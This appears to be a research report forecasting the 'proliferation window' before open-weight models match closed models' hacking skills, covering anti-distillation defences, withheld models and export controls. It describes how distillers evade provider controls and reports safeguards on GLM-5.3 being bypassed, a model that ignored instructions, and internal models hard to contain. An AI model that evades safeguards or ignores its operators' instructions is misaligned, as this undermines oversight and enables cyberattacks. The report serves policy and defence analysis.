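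where λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose two words are almost equally good, with scores of 2.0 and 1.9, and a third is clearly wrong, with a score of −4. The teacher would normally choose them 52%, 47% and 0.1% of the time. If the adjustment adds 1 to both the second and the third, the probabilities become 29%, 71% and 0.2%. The teacher now prefers the word that teaches less but still almost never writes the wrong one. Over hundreds of tokens, these small changes can make the reasoning much less useful to a student.

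In a test on grade-school maths problems with a 7B teacher and a 3B student, a setting that reduced the teacher's accuracy by 20% reduced the student's by about 40%. A 20% loss would hurt a company that sells its model on quality. Opus 4.6 scored 60% on CAISI's programming test PortBench, and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%. Losing a fifth of its score would bring Opus down to 48% and remove three quarters of its lead.

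*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which unnatural reasoning is harder to imitate but less useful to customers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewriting the reasoning after the teacher has finished avoids this trade-off. On the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, students trained on the rewritten reasoning scored about 10%, close to random guessing, while the teacher's accuracy improved.

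Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, compared nine defences under the same conditions. A 14B teacher answered 10,000 prompts on maths, programming and general topics. Jiang altered the answers in a different way for each defence, and then trained a 7B student on them. The table shows the strongest version of each kind:

| Defence | Student, maths | Student, code | Loss in teacher's maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
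| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | – |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 24% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 13% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 84% |

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that made a large difference, and it did so only in maths. Jiang suggests that students still learn to code despite every defence because a working program contains the solution, so they can learn from it without an explanation. If so, hiding reasoning slows distillation less for simple programming tasks than for maths. OpenAI's results suggest that it does slow distillation for harder security work.

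When Jiang removed the reasoning from the teacher's answers, the teacher's own maths score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. This is puzzling because the teacher had already written those answers, so the final results should have stayed as accurate. The removal may have deleted or garbled many of them. If so, the experiment overstates how much removing the reasoning harms both customers and the student. A commercial model that reasons privately and then gives a complete answer avoids this problem. Jiang also tested only one pair of models, both from the Qwen family.

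### Making extra accounts less useful

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that leaves each customer's answers as good as before. A language model picks each token partly at random, and a number called a seed determines the random choices. Normally every request gets a fresh seed. Under this method, the seed depends on the question's topic and how many times the account has asked about it. Every account's fifth question about fractions, for example, gets the same seed. One customer's answers still vary as usual, but a distiller who spreads similar questions over many accounts collects many nearly identical answers.

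In theory, if K accounts make T requests each, the gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). In the simplest case of shared seeds, every account gets the same sequence of outputs, so extra accounts add nothing new and the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. For 50 accounts, that makes the gap about seven times larger (√50 ≈ 7.1).

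The measured effects were smaller. Diao and colleagues used a large Qwen model as the teacher and fine-tuned three students on its answers:

| Test and student | Before distillation | Ordinary answers | Shared seeds | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths), Llama 8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math 7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
| MATH (harder problems), Llama 8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
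| MATH, DeepSeek-Math 7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| HumanEval (programming), Qwen 7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

The students lost between a fifth and nearly half of what they would have gained. That probably overstates the effect on a large campaign, because nine of every ten prompts were rewordings of another prompt. Developers usually want as many different questions as they can get, and Diao and colleagues expect the method to be weaker against broad distillation. They also offer no formal guarantee that the method works against a distiller who adapts to it.

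Watermarks help a provider detect copying after it has happened. The provider adds a faint statistical pattern to its model's choice of words and can later look for that pattern in another model's output. Diao and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that a student keeps detectable traces of the pattern even if only a small part of its training data was watermarked. This could help a company prove copying in court, but the student has already learned the skill by then. If the student's weights are public, the proof comes too late to affect the proliferation window.

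### What a test has to assume

Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich argue that nobody can judge these defences without specifying what the attacker has. They describe an attacker by a query budget (the total number of requests it can send), a prompt budget (the number of different prompts available to it) and an interface. The interface covers everything the service accepts and returns, such as system instructions, sampling settings, summaries and probabilities. They set no budget for what the attacker does on its own computers, because the provider can't limit it.

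The two budgets need separate numbers because another request costs cents, while a good new prompt may take an expert to write. Bans and prices limit the query budget but don't affect the prompts a developer already owns.

Nearly all published tests, including Jiang's and the test of rewritten reasoning, assume that the attacker sends each prompt once and trains on the replies unchanged. Antidistillation sampling reduced the student model's accuracy by about 40% under those assumptions, but by only a few percent when the attacker was stronger and still realistic.

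Libon and colleagues recommend basing the attacker's budget on what the attacker would otherwise have to spend, such as the cost of training a comparable model from scratch. On that basis, a well-funded lab could afford far more queries than any of these experiments allowed. Forecasters should therefore treat the published results as upper limits on protection. Libon and colleagues also warn that an overrated defence can be worse than none if companies and policymakers rely on it and stop looking for something better.

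### One model, many sellers

Even a good detection system works only on traffic the developer can see. CNAS explains how much that depends on where the customer buys access:

| Route to the model | What the model's developer can see |
|---|---|
| The developer's own service | Prompts, identity, network origin and behaviour over time |
| A cloud company, such as Amazon Web Services | Little or nothing, though the cloud company can see all of it |
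| A routing service, such as OpenRouter | The prompts, but not who sent them |
| A transfer station | The prompts, under false identities and mixed with ordinary requests |

Cloud companies promise their customers privacy. Amazon, for example, says that "users' inputs and model outputs are not shared with any model providers". This protects customers such as hospitals and banks, but it also means that Anthropic may not notice a campaign to distill Claude on Amazon's servers. The cloud companies have less reason than Anthropic to look for one, since they earn money from every model they host, including those of the Chinese firms accused of distillation.

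A campaign that uses several sellers looks small to each of them. CNAS recommends that companies pool warning signs in a shared database, without revealing customers' prompts. The Frontier Model Forum's members already share some information. But when CNAS published its report in June 2026, xAI was not a member, and uncertainty about competition and privacy law was slowing cooperation.

Distillers get some of their data without anyone using a suspicious account. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of news coverage, reports that some labs bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers. The people in those conversations were presumably doing ordinary work, so checks on accounts and prompts would have found little wrong.

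A lab can also distil from an open-weight model that another lab has already trained on the closed model's outputs. The proliferation window therefore depends on the most successful distiller rather than the average one. Suppose a provider's controls have an independent 70% chance of stopping each of six labs. The chance of stopping all six is only about 12% (0.7⁶), and if one lab succeeds and publishes its weights, the others can distil from its model.

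### The cost to honest customers

A provider could make distillation very hard by making its service worse for everyone, so its defences are limited by what customers will tolerate. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports Anthropic's claims that its new defences wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests and are roughly as robust as those that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) adds that customers may have to pay for a blocked request even if they get no response.

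Wrongly blocking 0.1% of requests is negligible for someone asking one question, but an agent may send a hundred requests to finish one task. If errors were independent, up to 9.5% of such tasks would be wrongly blocked at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). But the errors probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as studying how models reason, so most customers would notice nothing and a few would be blocked repeatedly.

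O'Shei objects to hidden reasoning for another reason. It makes copying harder, but it also takes a safety check away from the people running agents. Customers pay for the reasoning tokens, and the reasoning is often where they first see that an agent has stopped following instructions. Without it, they may not notice until the agent has done something destructive.

The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest subtly altering answers only for suspected distillers. This spares most customers, but an honest customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it, which could be more harmful than an open refusal. The agencies also report that the accused firms already check what they collect for signs of such countermeasures.

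### Has any control lengthened the lag?

The controls in place until mid-2026 do not seem to have delayed distillation much. The three agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and Kimi K3 in July, so if the allegation is correct, Moonshot collected the data and trained on it within about seven weeks. Some other dates in their advisory are wrong, so this is weak evidence.

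It is too early to judge the newer defences. Anthropic announced its results on 12 October and OpenAI on 20 November. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and probably collected much of its data before the defences took full effect. The lag also varies a lot between models. R1, Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo were between 64 and 175 days behind on the day their weights came out, so it would take several more releases to distinguish a two-month effect from ordinary variation.

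Distillers may also have moved to Google's Gemini 4 since Anthropic and OpenAI cracked down. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) summarises an unconfirmed report by The Information that Gemini 4 has become their main target. Google is now banning suspicious accounts as well. Blocking access to one teacher model sets a follower back at most by the gap between that model and the next best one, and the leading closed models are close in capability. The controls would therefore have to work at every leading company to add much to the lag.

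If they did, it would matter a great deal where the reduction fell in Anthropic's range of 90% to 99%. At the rate alleged for Alibaba's affiliates, a developer could collect a million answers in under two days. A 90% reduction would extend that to 16 days, which would hardly affect a forecast, but a 99% reduction would extend it to about five months, longer than most estimates of the hacking lag on short tasks.

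Nobody has published counts of the tokens extracted from every provider before and after each new control. Those counts would show whether distillation campaigns shrank or only moved to other providers.

The companies could also run an experiment that outsiders can't, because a provider knows roughly what a campaign collected before its new defences and what one could collect now. It could fine-tune the same open-weight model on each set and compare the results. Based on the calculation for a student of R1's design, training on ten million exchanges would cost tens of thousands of dollars. OpenAI's comparison of exact reasoning with summaries is a step towards this, but it doesn't measure how much worse a student performs when it gets less data.

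Until such results exist, a forecaster can at least put an upper limit on the delay that access controls cause. If access to closed models shortens the lag in general ability by two to four months, controls on that access can lengthen it by at most that much, and imperfect controls will add less. Limits on volume matter much less for a single dangerous skill. Even if they cut volume by 99%, a campaign of the alleged size could collect 20,000 answers in about three days. The protection comes instead from the closed model's refusal to answer dangerous requests and the filters that check its output.

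## What happens to the timeline when a model is withheld or restricted by law?

Withholding a model can delay followers who would have learned from it, but it also makes the published lag shorter than the real one. The best case to study is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. Open-weight models took a little under five months to come close to it at building exploits, and about seven months to match it in long attacks and general ability. That is roughly the usual lag for hacking, so any effect of the restriction was too small to see in a single case.

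### When did open-weight models match Mythos Preview?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and shared it with companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and with more than 40 other organisations. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic set aside $100 million in credits so that these organisations could fix flaws in their own code before the model, or a similar one, became widely available.

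Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of building exploits. It put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The model's advantage in finding flaws was less clear because earlier models were already good at that. Epoch also found that an early internal version was only about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Counting from February, when Anthropic's staff first had access, would therefore probably start the timeline too early.

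The first claims of a match with Mythos came in June and concerned finding flaws. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that the security company Semgrep had tested GLM-5.2 on a common type of web flaw, which lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. GLM-5.2 scored about 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, which put it in roughly the same range as Mythos. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability was level with that of Opus 4.6, a model from February.

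Kimi K3 still trailed the top American models in July, scoring 32.2% on ExploitBench against their average of 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Mythos Preview had scored 57% in CAISI's previous round of tests.

GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview in late August. Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) described the same findings more cautiously, as a near match.

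The clearest result is for Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's older ones. The two models did about equally well, and neither completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so Kimi K3.1 Pro has very probably caught up with both in hacking. The comparison is less direct for general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, and Fable 5 is about as capable overall as Mythos Preview.

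| Open-weight model | Months after 7 April | Compared with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 2.3 | Similar at finding one type of flaw, weaker at hacking overall |
| Kimi K3 | under 4 | Well behind at building exploits |
| GLM-5.3 | under 5 | Close at building exploits |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 7 | Level or better in long attacks, and probably in general ability |

These figures are typical for hacking, where the usual lag is four to five months for short tasks and about seven for long attacks. Seven months is longer than the average lag in general ability on the ECI, which is four months, or six under Epoch's stricter rule. That comparison mixes two indexes, and an average over many days is a different measure from the wait for one particular model.

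### Why one case cannot isolate the effect

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. If followers normally need five months to match a new closed model, that date fits two explanations. One is that followers could do nothing without access to the model, so their five months started when Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June and ended in early November. The other is that withholding made no difference and the five months ended in early September, but an unusually large jump in ability could have added two more months.

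The size of the jump also makes it harder to tell whether withholding caused a delay. If open-weight models had stayed four to seven months behind the old trend in hacking, they would have needed another seven months to match a model that far above it, and would have caught up between March and June 2027. They caught up in November 2026, so something sped them up over the same period. That speedup could have hidden a delay from withholding.

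Followers could also distill from GPT-5.5, which was on sale. In CAISI's tests, it beat Mythos Preview on security puzzles but was weaker at building exploits. Withholding Mythos Preview for 63 days therefore deprived followers of one of several strong models.

A model may also learn to hack without being distilled from one that demonstrates hacking. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and its ability came from training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. According to KrASIA, Z.ai similarly described GLM-5.3 as a model for "frontier coding with emergent cyber capabilities", though the company had also trained it on security tasks. Ordinary customers could never query Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for vetted organisations, but Kimi K3.1 Pro still matched it within five months. If much of the skill comes from general coding ability, a lab that withholds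 hacking help while selling access to an excellent coding model is restricting less than it appears to.

To isolate the effect of withholding a model, an analyst would need to compare many withheld models with many similar ones that went on sale immediately. But labs withhold the models they find most alarming, so the two groups would differ from the start.

### A longer window and a shorter published lag

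Withholding a model denies followers a teacher, which should lengthen the proliferation window. It also moves the date from which analysts start counting. In this invented example, a lab reaches a capability in January and either sells the model quickly or holds it back:

| | Sold after one month | Sold after five months |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model goes on sale | February | June |
| Open-weight model matches it | July | September |
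| Proliferation window | 6 months | 8 months |
| Lag counted from the sale | 5 months | 3 months |

Holding the model back gives the world two more months, but readers of the published figures would conclude that open-weight models were catching up faster. Something like this happened in 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 148 days counted from Fable 5's release but 211 days from the announcement of Mythos Preview.

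If a lab never sells a model, there is no public figure for how far other models lag behind it. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The report did not say how many months ahead these models were. If they were three months ahead, an open-weight model five months behind the public frontier would be eight months behind the internal one.

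The extra time before followers catch up doesn't help outside defenders prepare, because they can't use a model that stays inside the lab. They might first encounter the capability when a follower releases a model that has it and that anyone can download.

If a lab uses an internal model to write training data for the models it sells, outsiders can still distil from the internal model indirectly, through those models. They would get a weaker version of the original, and later than if they had distilled from it directly. Meanwhile the lab can use the internal model in its own research, which may widen its real lead over outsiders.

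### What governments have done

The US government has taken measures against distillers and, briefly, restricted American models themselves. In a memorandum issued on 23 April 2026, NSTM-4, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to CNAS, the memorandum previewed steps to help companies defend themselves and to hold the distillers accountable. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify, punish and deter distillation campaigns. It was still a bill when CNAS described it on 2 June. The later advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI gives companies advice on detecting distillation.

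Punishment comes after the distillation campaign, when the follower already has the data, and it cannot recall weights the follower has published. Sanctions could still lengthen the lag for later models if they deterred the next campaign or cut the follower off from chips and cloud services. A law that helped rival providers share warning signs might work sooner.

The most drastic measure restricted access to the teacher models themselves. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to DW. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic cut off all customers to ensure compliance. Officials feared that users could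 get around the models' safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the order's legal basis was hard to judge because the government had not published it.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* dates the end of the controls to 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. The department wrote that exporting the models no longer required a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

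The 19-day suspension is very unlikely to have delayed followers by more than 19 days. But it bears on the allegation that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, because it reduced the time Moonshot had to collect that data and train on it. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days in June and about 16 in July before 17 July, when Moonshot was already promoting Kimi K3 at a conference in Shanghai. At the rate Anthropic alleges for Alibaba's affiliates, Moonshot could have collected over ten million answers in those days, but it would have had very little time to train on them. Unless Moonshot kept training until it published the weights, the data probably played a smaller part than the allegation suggests.

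### How chip controls interact with distillation

American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips and to the machines that make them. CNAS describes distillation as one way around the shortage, since the provider's chips generate the data.

This makes distillation more valuable to a lab with fewer chips. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power, and would need 20 of them to make the training data that it now gets from a closed model. Losing the closed model leaves it with 80 units for everything else. A lab with only 50 units would be left with 30, a much larger proportional loss. If the frontier's effective compute grows 13-fold a year, the central estimate used earlier, the delays are:

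| What the lab loses | Computing power left for training | Added lag |
|---|---|---|
| Closed teacher | 80 of 100 | 1.0 month |
| Half its chips | 50 of 100 | 3.2 months |
| Both | 30 of 100 | 5.6 months |

The combined delay is longer than the sum of the two separate delays. The quantities are invented, but the pattern holds whenever making the data takes a fixed amount of work. Chip controls push labs towards distillation if they don't restrict it too. Labs that are short of chips are the most affected by controls on distillation.

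Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much a lab can do with its own chips. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power spent on later training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. In July, Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. By October, further training of the same model had brought it level with Mythos 5. Some of the tasks or example answers may have come from closed models, but Moonshot had to find the computing power for the reinforcement learning, and it evidently found enough despite the export controls.

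Ahmed reported in late November that Chinese models might lag by up to nine months. A lag that long would have precedent, since Chinese models averaged seven months behind between 2023 and 2025, and open-weight models already trail by eight to ten months on private tests. But it would be a big increase from the four-month average on the ECI. An increase that large would take a shock about the size of the one in the last row of the table, where labs lose both their closed teachers and half their relative computing power.

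There is no sign yet that the new defences against distillation have lengthened the lag. AISI found in December that the gap in hacking ability had "broadly held". But Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, before the defences could have had much effect, so the next generation of Chinese models will be a better test. For closed models on sale in late November 2026, a nine-month lag would end in late August 2027. Nine months is a reasonable upper estimate for general ability, but the evidence so far does not make it the most likely one.

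### The follower's decision to publish

A capability becomes impossible to control only when a follower publishes the weights, and in 2026 two Chinese companies took precautions before doing so. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but at first gave it only to trusted security partners for testing, and planned to release it to everyone else two weeks later. Z.ai wrote in its launch post, quoted by traeai, that the model's skills "create clear dual-use risks" and that it was "therefore taking a staged approach to release". A researcher at Concordia AI, the Chinese safety organisation, said that to their knowledge no Chinese lab had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying a release of weights, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

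Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary guardrail with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at building exploits. Two weeks is enough to fix some flaws and ship a couple of browser updates, but it did not produce strong safeguards. Fasano and colleagues later got past them in at least 64% of attempts. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported in October that Irregular also found the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

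Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less dangerous by removing cyberattack material from its training data (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model's score on one hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but Kimi K3 had scored only 33%, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Because points near the top of a scale are harder to gain, the share is larger in log-odds, at about a quarter. Moonshot had made the whole improvement in roughly three months, so the removal set it back by something like two to four weeks.

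The loss may also be easy to reverse. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of a model that was already public, so the removal probably did not affect what Kimi K3 had learned about hacking in pre-training. Someone with the weights could train it on their own hacking exercises. The version Moonshot published still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

Other developers have become less willing to publish. Meta has backed away from its open policy, and in November 2026 Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. If every developer near the frontier withheld its weights, the proliferation window would stay open until one of them changed its mind or somebody stole a model.

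When a company withholds a model, the delay is only as long as its lead over the next company willing to publish. After Kimi K3.1 Pro, the next serious candidate to beat Fable 5 was Amazon's Ergo, which came out 27 days later and did not beat it. If Moonshot had kept its weights private, the wait for an open-weight model at that level would have been at least four weeks longer. Forecasters cannot assume that the leading open developer will keep publishing, and if it stopped, the added delay could be longer than that from most of the access controls American companies have tried.

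### The case against restriction

The simplest objection to restriction is that it comes too late. Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that open-weight models are already extremely useful for many offensive tasks, so nobody can reserve these abilities for well-meaning users. This claim was overstated in June, when no open-weight model could build exploits nearly as well as Mythos Preview. It has been much harder to dismiss since November, at least for models of that generation.

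A second objection is that restriction hurts defenders more than attackers. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe complains that defenders could not get Mythos while attackers could download a model not far behind it. Saxe expects criminals to start selling access to open-weight models hosted on private servers, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. An attacker could then use a large model without owning the hardware or dealing with a hosting company that might notice the misuse.

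The record of Project Glasswing partly supports both sides. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. One member, Palo Alto Networks, estimated that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Those organisations got a head start, and everyone outside the programme had to wait for them to fix shared software.

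But some of that increase probably came from the $100 million in credits, since earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. If older models find flaws nearly as well, defenders without access to Mythos lost less than Saxe suggests, because they could buy most of the same help elsewhere. An attacker who needed a working exploit could not get comparable help elsewhere.

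Restricting a model by law has wider drawbacks. Anthropic objected that applying the June standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but almost no developer could show that nobody will ever get past a model's safeguards. Customers who lose an American model also have alternatives. By August, an outside test of difficult software projects ranked the Chinese model GLM-5.3 second only to Fable 5. A long suspension would push foreign companies towards Chinese models and reduce American labs' revenue, without removing the capability from the market.

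AISI describes the benefits of open weights as well as the risks. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending data to a provider, and can adapt it to its own work. No company can withdraw or change the model later. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. If developers were persuaded not to publish weights, every user would lose these benefits, including the great majority who have no interest in hacking.

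These objections apply most strongly to restrictions that treat everyone alike. Anthropic's April release delayed general access but let defenders use the model during the delay. The June order also cut off Mythos 5's vetted users for two weeks. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that officials were still arguing over how to release Anthropic's models when GLM-5.2 came out as a free download, four days into the suspension.

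## How can a proliferation window be forecast?

If a closed model shows a new hacking ability today, past experience suggests that somebody will publish an open-weight model with the same ability in about six months, with a probable range of four to ten. Forecasters can extrapolate from how long earlier abilities took to spread, or add up the time a follower needs for each stage of the work. Extrapolation gives the better starting figure because it includes delays that nobody thought to list. Adding up stages is better for estimating the effect of a change, such as a new access control or a company that stops publishing.

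### Extrapolating from past lags

The forecaster collects earlier abilities that resemble the new one and records how long each took to go from a closed model to a published open-weight one. Close resemblance matters more than the number of cases. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind closed models on short hacking tasks but nearly seven months behind on a long simulated attack, so a forecast about long attacks should give little weight to lags on short tasks. Cloutier and colleagues argue that every benchmark is a product of its era. Lags measured when models mostly answered questions may therefore be a poor guide to agents.

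A forecaster needs to know how long other developers will take to match today's frontier models, but most published lags are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the frontier was at the level those developers have now reached. The two can differ a lot. In July 2026, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind on the ECI, but expected Chinese models to take between eight and a half and 11 months to match Mythos Preview. A forecaster with only backward-looking figures should therefore use a range that extends further above the central estimate than below it.

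Some abilities in the collection will have no open-weight match yet. Leaving them out makes the forecast window too short, and so does treating their waits as if they ended today. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, works here too. It counts each unfinished wait for as long as it has lasted and then removes it from the calculation.

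Suppose four abilities took 4, 5, 7 and 9 months to spread, and a fifth is still unmatched after 6 months (all invented):

| Month | Still waiting just before | Matched | Share unmatched afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The unmatched share falls below half in month 7, so the median wait is seven months. Without the fifth ability, it would have been six. The calculation assumes that recent abilities spread at the same rate as older ones. If closed labs have just made an unusually large advance, the abilities not yet matched will tend to take longer to spread, and the estimate will still be too short.

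The forecaster also has to decide whether the lag is changing. If the time open-weight models need to catch up halves with each era, as Cloutier and colleagues claim, the next era's lag would be about 2.4 months, half the 4.8 months they measured for agents. Their claim is based on only three eras and some debatable choices of model, so a steady lag is the safer assumption.

### Adding up the stages

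After a closed model acquires an ability, the window can be divided like this:

window = time before release + wait for the follower's next training run + training + time to publish

The history of Kimi K3.1 Pro shows roughly how long each stage can take. The timeline starts on the day Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview. The possible teacher is Fable 5, the comparable model that went on sale in June.

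| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Before general release | 24 February to 9 June | 105 |
| Moonshot finishes its previous model, Kimi K3 | 9 June to 16 July | 37 |
| Moonshot trains Kimi K3 further | 16 July to 23 October | 99 |
| Moonshot sells access but has not published the weights | 23 October to 4 November | 12 |
| Total | | 253 |

These dates show that the time went into a full round of further training, with reinforcement learning and experiments, which took Moonshot up to 99 days. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers can take just days. At Z.ai, 59 days passed between the releases of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The dates don't show that Moonshot learned anything from Fable 5, or that it waited for Kimi K3's launch before starting on the next model.

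Data collection has no row of its own because it can overlap with other stages. When a new teacher appears, a follower is usually partway through a training run and can collect the teacher's answers while that run finishes. When stages happen at the same time, the forecast should count only the longest.

Suppose a follower starts a new training run every three months and can add new data only at the start. A teacher released at a random time will come out, on average, six weeks before the next run starts. Training then takes three months and publishing about two weeks, so the follower's model comes out about five months after the teacher. If the follower needs a second run to master the ability, the total is eight months. The lags that AISI and others have measured for hacking mostly fall between four and eight months, so this calculation is plausible, although nobody has checked it against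 followers' actual schedules.

Because of this overlap, a control on access can also make distillation much slower without lengthening the window. If a control cut volume by 90%, a campaign of the size alleged for Alibaba's affiliates would still collect a million answers in 16 days. That fits within a six-week wait, so the window would not lengthen. A 99% cut would stretch collection to about five months, three and a half months longer than the wait. In a particular case, a short delay could have no effect, or it could make the follower miss the start of a run and lose three months.

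Once a company has decided to publish a model's weights, doing so typically takes about two weeks. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to UK AISI / CAISI. Kimi K3.1 Pro took 12 days and GLM-5.3 took two weeks. But this stage has no upper limit, because a company can change its mind. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) points out that "open-weight" only "describes an intention" until the weights are available.

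The move to cheap hardware comes after the window closes, because by then no provider controls the model. This stage matters for forecasts about attackers who have only a gaming computer. In the past it took roughly three to nine months, but it can overlap with the earlier stages if a developer publishes small versions alongside the large one, as DeepSeek did with R1.

### A worked forecast

Suppose that on day 0 a closed model shows that it can carry out a kind of long network attack that no earlier model could. The base forecast is that an open-weight model with the same ability will appear after six months, with a range of four to ten. It assumes that:

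- the closed model goes on sale on day 0, and any months its developer had it before that come on top
- the ability spreads about as fast as earlier hacking abilities, for which AISI measured lags of four to seven months in July 2026 and Barry six to seven in October
- the lag could return to the ten months at the top of AISI's range for 2025
- access controls, chip supplies and followers' willingness to publish stay roughly as they were when those lags were measured
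- there is a one in ten chance that the window closes before month 4 and a one in ten chance that it lasts beyond month 10

The table changes one assumption at a time. The estimates are in months after day 0.

| Change | What it assumes | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As above | 6 | 4 to 10 |
| Stronger access controls | They remove half of distillation's benefit, which is a threefold saving (m = 3), while the frontier's effective compute grows tenfold a year (g = 10) | 8.9 | 6.9 to 12.9 |
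| Teacher withheld for three months | Half of the delay affects followers; the range covers none to all of it | 7.5 | 4 to 13 |
| Leading follower doesn't publish | The next one is two months behind; the range covers eight days to three months | 8 | 4.3 to 13 |
| No follower publishes | Nobody steals or leaks the weights either | No end | No end |

The last two finite ranges add the shortest delay to the bottom of the base range and the longest delay to the top, so they cover somewhat more probability than the base range does.

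If **stronger controls** remove half of the benefit in log terms, a threefold saving falls to a factor of √3, or about 1.7. The delay is 12 × log(√3) / log(10), or 2.9 months. This estimate is probably too long, for three reasons.

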